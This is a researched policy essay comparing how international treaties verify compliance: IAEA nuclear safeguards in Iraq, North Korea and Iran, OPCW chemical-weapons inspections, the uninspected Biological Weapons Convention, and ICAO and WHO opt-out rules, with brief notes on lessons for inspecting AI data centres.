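The times in the middle column pessimistically assume that the state has already built and tested its secret workshops and made all the other parts of the bomb, according to the glossary passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If so, a government that took metal just after an inspection could finish the remaining component weeks before the next one. For the most dangerous materials, inspection can therefore guarantee that others will find out, but not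 in time to stop the bomb.

### From inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors with 35 member states. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear industries, and all the agency's members elect the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto.

If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and recommend suspending the state's membership rights. These penalties matter little to a government that wants a bomb. Only the Security Council, where the veto applies, or individual governments can impose heavier ones.

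Member states have fairly tight control over the agency. They approve its budget and choose its head, and a state can reject particular inspectors. The power to reject inspectors protects governments against spies, but a government with something to hide can also use it to turn away the most experienced inspectors.

### Iraq and the missing half of the declaration

Iraq joined the NPT at the start, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. They counted the reactor fuel and found it all there. In undeclared buildings on the same site, scientists were learning to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. The safeguards agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors checked only what governments declared.

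Outsiders learned the extent of the nuclear programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team that was photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Over the following years the IAEA destroyed or removed what remained of the programme. Inspectors were much more effective with the Council's orders behind them than under the NPT alone.

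The failure led to three changes. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand "special inspections" of places a state had not declared. It also told states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of waiting until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency began to accept intelligence from governments and to collect dust samples, in which a few particles can reveal enrichment.

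The third change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that each state can adopt on top of its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on site. About 140 states have a protocol in force. Adoption remains voluntary, and Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, have never signed one. The IAEA can assure the world that a country has no undeclared nuclear material only if the protocol is in force there.

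Iraq also provides the best evidence that inspectors can clear a country of suspicion. They returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks, and American investigators later confirmed his finding.

### North Korea, caught and not stopped

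North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The new sampling methods quickly showed this to be false. One isotope of plutonium decays steadily into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Samples from the plant at Yongbyon had several different ages, which meant North Korea had separated plutonium more than once.

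American satellite pictures also pointed to two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

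North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a second, secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after that test.

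Detection worked almost perfectly. It gave other governments more than a decade to act, far longer than the one-month goals in the table require, but they had no remedy that was both strong enough and acceptable to them. War would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Inspectors have had no access since 2009. The IAEA can still monitor the sites by satellite, and it reported in November 2026 that North Korea was enlarging an enrichment plant (Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)).

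### Iran from the 2015 deal to the strikes

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and that the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran kept adding centrifuges despite the sanctions.

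The 2015 deal instead offered Iran relief from sanctions if it enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, held no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, applied the Additional Protocol and admitted inspectors to its centrifuge workshops. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its extra work under the deal at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

The deal's negotiators also found a way around the veto. Resolution 2231 lifted the Council's old sanctions, but a participant could accuse Iran of serious cheating, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so under this "snapback" the veto favoured enforcement. The resolution was to lapse ten years after the deal's adoption, according to its text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing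 Book 2026* (2026).

The United States was the first government to leave the Iran nuclear deal, in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. No inspector or court could penalise it for leaving. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, and no other state without nuclear weapons under the NPT had ever made uranium of that grade.

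That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Nearly all the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade had also been done. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60 per cent has less than one.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

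France, Germany and Britain started the snapback in August 2025, shortly before it would have expired. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations, so it failed without a veto. Sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions were restored. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a meeting in June 2026 at which both said the Council had finished with the subject. A year after the snapback, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair, and nobody had restored its panel of experts (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). The voting rule formally restored the sanctions, but it couldn't make two permanent members help apply them.

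### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to a procedure for resuming inspections, then cancelled it in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. In early June inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant on the Gulf coast. It was still the only site they could visit in November, when Murphy (2026) reported from the latest Board meeting in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

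For the rest of Iran's declared sites, the agency relies largely on commercial satellite images. These showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but satellites cannot detect a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel. In October the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that there was no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants, but that nothing could replace going inside (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). The agency also doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is. Iran declared it shortly before the first strikes, which began before inspectors could visit.

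The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, so Iran can probably make much less new material than before. They also caused the world to lose track of the material Iran already had. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg. Under the agency's own standard, they should recheck such uranium every month, but they have not seen it for almost a year and a half.

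Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said in November that the agency can't demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). He is partly right. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, citing resolutions by the agency's members that call such attacks a breach of international law. But the agency can't punish the United States or Israel any more than it can punish Iran. Eslami's complaint also doesn't explain why inspectors can't visit the 13 declared sites that the June 2025 strikes missed. Grossi insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations on its own.

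Five times, the Board put off its duty to report the 2025 finding, hoping Iran would cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed. The next month, Russia and China also voted against putting Grossi's briefing on the Security Council's agenda, a procedural question they couldn't veto. In 2006 they had let the Council act on a similar report.

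### Who escapes the rules

Grossi said IAEA inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and drawn conclusions for 179 states (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). But the conclusions mean much less for the states with nuclear weapons.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, and the agency chooses which to visit. It certifies that material in the selected plants stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, the agency inspects only particular plants and materials. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes both arrangements. Neither arrangement limits how many bombs a state builds elsewhere.

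India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but eventually gained access to civilian nuclear trade anyway. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later barred nuclear sales to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. India tested again in 1998. The United States, which wanted India as a partner, later offered it civilian nuclear trade, and in September 2008 persuaded the suppliers, who decide by consensus, to exempt it. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and remained free to use the other eight for any purpose.

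Supporters of India's exemption said that inspectors would see more of its nuclear industry and that India had not spread nuclear technology to other countries. Critics replied that imported fuel for the 14 reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The exemption also gave India the nuclear trade that other states had earned by giving up nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has asked for the same treatment.

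### How much credit the treaty deserves

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Since the NPT took effect, only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first bombs. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty, and the IAEA then checked its records. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. North Korea is the only state known to have joined the NPT and later built a bomb.

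These numbers alone can't show what the treaty did, because governments that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out. In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when they compared parties with non-parties. Parties were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The method can't account for every reason a government might seek the bomb, but it accounts for more than a simple count does.

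Other scholars give more of the credit to power. In "The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation" (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that few states have both the motive and the opportunity to build nuclear weapons. A country under a strong ally's protection doesn't need a bomb, and a weak country without such an ally may be attacked before it finishes one. Nicholas Miller found in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014) that American sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way. They mainly deter governments that depend on the United States from starting one, which is why studies of sanctions in force make them look useless.

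The explanations overlap, because a sanctions threat needs a rule that defines the offence and someone to detect it, and the NPT and its inspectors supply both. But when a government friendly to the United States gave up a programme, direct American pressure was usually involved. South Korea dropped its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after American officials called the alliance into question. Taiwan had IAEA inspectors at its research reactor, but the decisive evidence about its weapons work came from a Taiwanese scientist informing for the CIA, and in 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

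## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors and one without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, make no such exception. They forbid every party, including the United States and Russia, to develop, make, keep or pass on the weapons they cover.

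Both treaties deal with dual-use science by banning purposes. Under the chemical treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling bombs. The biological treaty applies much the same test to microbes and toxins. Governments therefore don't have to amend the ban whenever someone invents a new poison, but inspectors can't see what a person intends. The chemical treaty has an organisation of about 500 people in The Hague to check compliance, while the biological treaty has only a support unit of four in Geneva.

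### Declarations and factory visits

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states, which hold a conference every year, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), by the Russian state news agency TASS. They elect an Executive Council of 41 states for two-year terms. If there is no consensus, the conference and the council each need a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, and no state has a veto.

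Each party declares any chemical weapons it has, its former weapons plants, and the civilian sites that make or use certain chemicals. The treaty lists these chemicals in three schedules, and the rules depend on how useful each chemical is to weapon makers and to industry.

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Almost none | A state may hold no more than one tonne in all, for research, medicine or protection |
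| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and ingredient of mustard gas | Moderate | Inspections of up to 96 hours, with 48 hours' notice |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large, for example in plastics | Inspections of up to 24 hours, with 120 hours' notice |

Inspectors can also visit other large plants that make organic chemicals. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared. These visits are cooperative, and inspectors mainly compare a plant with its declaration. A secret plant would not be on their list. Nuclear inspection in Iraq had the same weakness before 1991.

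### How a factory keeps its secrets

Chemical companies helped governments work out the inspection rules and hosted trial inspections. The companies wanted to prove that they made no nerve gas and still keep their production methods secret from competitors.

Inspectors can test a sample without learning a company's full recipe. They can use a machine that separates the sample's ingredients and identifies each by its pattern of fragments. In "blinded" mode, the software compares the sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. The screen shows whether any of those are present and hides the other ingredients. A company can also ask inspectors to read sensitive papers on site instead of taking copies away.

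Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, OPCW staff see only the information they need for their work and sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If someone leaks a secret, the Director-General can lift that person's legal immunity so that a court can hear the case. The OPCW is not liable, so a company that lost a valuable formula might have only a former inspector to sue. Anyone who wants to inspect AI data centres will face a similar problem. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) name the chemical treaty among their models.

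### The inspection nobody has requested

Any party to the treaty can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection at any place in another party's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. By contrast, a demand for a special inspection at the IAEA needs the backing of the Director General and usually the Board.

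The accused state can get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. Until then, the inspectors can monitor the exits and search departing vehicles. Article IX of the treaty, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges the accused state to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, but also lets it protect sensitive installations. It may cover equipment, lock away papers, or open only a random selection of rooms. If it withholds something, it must try to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

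No party has ever requested such an inspection. In the treaty's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it, but never used this procedure to check. An accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how its spies learned about it. The accused state can then wait up to five days after the first warning before letting inspectors in. If the team finds nothing, the state can cite an official report in its defence, and it may demand an inspection of one of its accuser's military bases in return. After almost thirty years without a request, the first one would also be a much graver diplomatic act than the drafters intended.

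In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that these governments, which were among the treaty's strongest supporters, should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Syria might have obstructed the inspectors or cleaned up before they arrived. But obstruction would itself have breached the treaty, and Syria's friends could not have found the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection.

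### 72,304 tonnes

The OPCW has done its best work on weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants during operations, counted the munitions going in, and checked that the agent had been destroyed. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American sarin rocket, which was also the last of the declared stocks.

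Destroying the declared chemical weapons took eleven years longer than the treaty allowed. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012, partly because burning or neutralising old shells near towns was slow, costly and unpopular. The other parties could have penalised them, but in December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to let the work continue under extra reporting and visits. This was probably sensible, since both countries were plainly destroying their weapons, but it meant that the treaty's two strongest members broke a legal deadline without penalty.

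The total covers only what states declared, and Syria later showed how much a declaration could leave out.

### Syria and the vote of 2018

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. The Security Council backed the deal with a resolution. By June 2014, less than a year after the attack and while the civil war continued, ships had carried away the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared.

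Syria had not surrendered all its chemical weapons, and gas attacks continued. The OPCW's inspectors could at first establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, so in 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN team to find out who was responsible. That team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In the autumn of 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal three times.

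The treaty's parties then bypassed the veto at a special conference in June 2018, where they voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the parties were rewriting the treaty by majority vote. The treaty does not expressly give the OPCW this job, but it requires the conference to oversee compliance, which is hard to do if the organisation may not say who broke the ban.

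In April 2020 the new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. Syria did not declare the weapons involved, and in April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights. The penalty, the first of its kind in the treaty's history, made little difference to a government that was winning its war with Russian help.

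The hidden weapons came to light after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July the Executive Council restored Syria's vote (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that the country now wants a timetable for finishing the work and an end to the special measures against it.

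Inspectors had documented the gaps in Syria's declaration for a decade, but they needed Assad's cooperation to fill them. As in Iraq, they got full access only after the government had lost a war.

### Poisonings and tear gas

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after contact with it. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived another Novichok poisoning. In both cases the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the findings of the country that asked for help but did not name a culprit. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, with Russia's agreement.

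Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs (FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026)). They accused Russia of breaking both treaties and questioned whether it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. Russia denies the poisoning. Its envoy to the OPCW argued that the organisation can't discuss toxins because they fall under the biological treaty, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026).

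The argument that a frog toxin falls outside the chemical treaty is weak. The treaty covers any chemical that kills by its toxic action, whether synthetic or natural, and Schedule 1 includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. But the argument would still help the accused if it succeeded, because the biological treaty has no organisation that could take up the case. Other governments imposed the penalties themselves. Britain, for example, put sanctions on two Russian researchers (The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*).

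The war in Ukraine has brought a less deadly but far more frequent breach, the use of tear gas. The treaty lets police use it but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine counts 14,000 incidents, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care (Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). The OPCW confirmed tear gas in samples from the front in 2024 and 2025 but did not assign blame. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, with the OPCW's help, attributed one September 2024 attack to a Russian drone. A week later 34 countries and the EU called on the OPCW to identify those responsible (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Russia denies using banned weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

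In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW Executive Council by a single vote, which could not happen to its permanent seat on the Security Council. On 24 November 2026 it failed to regain its Executive Council seat, winning 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026)). Its envoy complained that one military and political bloc now holds more than a third of the seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026)). If he is right, the bloc has at least 14 of the 41 members, who could together block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The remaining 27 or fewer could not stop a challenge inspection in Russia, because stopping one takes 31 votes, but no member of the bloc has yet requested one.

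A shortage of money also limits the OPCW. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that it would suspend some operations from 1 December because members owed it 20 million euros, almost a quarter of its annual budget, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru (2026).

### The treaty without inspectors

Under the biological treaty, governments destroyed their own stocks and nobody checked. A party that suspects another of cheating can call a meeting of the parties or complain to the Security Council, where the veto applies. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Since the late 1980s the parties have also promised each other yearly reports on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many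 never send them. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack but has no standing team of inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries. Around the time the treaty took effect, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their germ weapons programme and hid much of it inside a civilian drug and vaccine organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

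In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues went to the city and plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Their paper, "The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" (1994), estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the deaths. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

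Defectors had already described the wider programme. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories.

### Talks that collapsed, and talks that continue

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the biological treaty. A draft by the negotiating body, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), would have required each state to send declarations to a new organisation. Later drafts added visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. Negotiators had a compromise text by 2001, but that July the United States rejected both the text and the whole approach. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. American drug companies had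 lobbied against routine visits. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspection would make cheating harder and riskier.

Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has to agree by consensus and report to a conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes the group's August session. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. States also disagree over export controls, because some want easier access to biotechnology and others want to keep the right to refuse sales. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. The group's last scheduled session is from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo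 Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Even an agreement in the BWC Working Group would not produce inspectors. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version of the text, proposed another working group to develop verification measures and report to the conference after next, due in 2032. The draft would also have raised the support unit's staff from four to seven. The consensus rule lets any party block even routine business. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting could not agree on its own programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025)).

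### Design or subject?

One explanation for the difference is that governments wrote the biological treaty too early and the United States later refused to add inspectors. Governments negotiated that treaty around 1970, when the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors. The Soviet government accepted on-site inspection for chemical weapons in 1987, and negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

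Iraq offers some evidence that inspections for biological weapons can work. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors were backed by Security Council orders and were searching a defeated country, and it still took four years to get that admission.

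The other explanation is that biology is much harder to inspect. In ideal conditions, a bacterium that divides every half hour has about 280 trillion descendants after a day, with a total weight of nearly 300 grams. The IAEA's method of accounting for plutonium is useless for something that multiplies like this. A state could keep a small seed stock in a freezer, grow a weapon from it in ordinary vaccine equipment and sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrived. Legal laboratories are a danger too. Anthrax letters killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory.

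Chemical weapons had also lost much of their military value before governments agreed to destroy them. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive gas, wind can blow it back at the attacker, and precise conventional weapons are often more effective. The US Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stock. Much of the 72,304 tonnes destroyed may therefore have been weapons that their owners no longer wanted, though the treaty made them destroy the weapons under inspection and made it hard to reverse the decision.

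The weapons' loss of military value only partly explains the record of the two treaties. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought them unreliable, and the same belief made Western governments willing to accept a treaty without inspectors. Soviet leaders, however, concluded that biological weapons were worth having. Chemical weapons remained useful to Bashar al-Assad in Syria against civilians who had no gas masks.

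The difference between chemicals and microbes probably explains most of the gap in routine inspection. Inspectors could not give the same assurance about a country's microbes that the OPCW gives about a declared stock of sarin. Treaty design matters more after a suspected attack or accident. The OPCW could test samples from Salisbury, name the Syrian air force as responsible for chemical attacks and take away Syria's vote. An organisation with similar powers over biological weapons could have demanded access to Sverdlovsk in 1979, while doctors still had fresh samples and witnesses remembered where the victims had been. Soviet leaders might have refused, but refusing would itself have been a breach, and other governments would not have had to argue for thirteen years about the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

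## Aviation and health: rules that bind unless a state objects

If anthrax escaped from a laboratory today, as it did in Sverdlovsk, the government would probably have to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing the outbreak, whatever its cause. The International Health Regulations impose this duty. They use an opt-out rule, so they bind every member except those that formally object in time. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) makes the safety rules for international flights in a similar way. Both are specialised UN agencies with almost every country as a member, but governments follow the aviation rules far more reliably.

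### Two ways to object

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes its standards in 19 annexes to the 1944 *Chicago Convention*, the treaty that created it. Under Article 90, a new annex or amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the ICAO Council, a body of 36 states that the full membership elects every three years. It normally takes effect within three months, unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. Under Article 38, a state that doesn't follow a standard must tell ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the standard has just changed, and ICAO then tells every other member. A state can opt out of almost any standard this way, but not the rules for flying over the high seas.

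All WHO members vote in the World Health Assembly, which can adopt regulations by simple majority but usually seeks consensus. After the Director-General notifies governments of an amendment, they have ten months to reject it or enter a reservation, and those that do neither are bound by it. Britain reviewed the 2024 amendments during that period and then accepted all of them, according to a government answer published by the UK Parliament.

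The health rule looks stricter as written, because a government that misses the deadline can't object later, while an airline regulator can declare a difference at any time.

Opt-out rules save a lot of time. The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and they bound more than 180 countries by September 2025. The Assembly also adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, but each state must ratify it, and it had not taken effect in any country as of December 2026.

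### How ICAO makes and audits a standard

A proposal for a new standard goes first to a group of technical experts, who draft the text. The Air Navigation Commission, made up of 19 aviation specialists, reviews the draft, sends it to governments and industry for comment, revises it and passes it to the Council. According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, the process usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects ranging from runway markings to pilots' licences.

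For decades ICAO did little to check whether governments applied its standards. That began to change after January 1990, when a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. ICAO started mandatory audits of its members in 1999. Its auditors examine a country's aviation law, the training of its inspectors and how it certifies airlines. If they find a serious problem that the government doesn't fix quickly, ICAO publishes a warning, which the industry calls a red flag.

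ICAO can't ground an airline for a red flag, but other governments may close their airports to a country's airlines if its requirements for certifying aircraft and crew fall below ICAO's minimum standards. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise each other's certificates only if those requirements meet the standards. Some proposals for regulating AI copy this arrangement.

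When the FAA downgrades a country, its airlines can't add routes to the United States. The European Union goes further and keeps a common list of airlines banned from its airspace, which can include every airline from a country. It published the first list in 2006, two years after an Egyptian charter plane crashed into the Red Sea with 148 people on board, most of them French. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018.

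Thailand shows how the steps work in sequence. ICAO's auditors found in early 2015 that the Thai aviation department had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published its red flag in June, and the FAA downgraded the country in December. The Thai government replaced the department with a new regulator, which recertified the country's international airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

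This pressure works on countries that want to fly to rich markets. It does less for passengers in a country whose airlines fly only domestic routes, and little against a country that has already lost access. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia seized hundreds of leased foreign aircraft and put them on its own register. ICAO gave Russia a red flag that June, but Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian airlines months earlier and had no access left to withdraw.

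The United States, whose regulator assesses many others, has faced the same kind of pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and other countries had relied on its judgment. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU did so a day later, while the FAA still maintained that it was safe. The FAA grounded it the day after the EU did. No international body had ordered it to, but it would otherwise have been almost alone in letting the aircraft fly.

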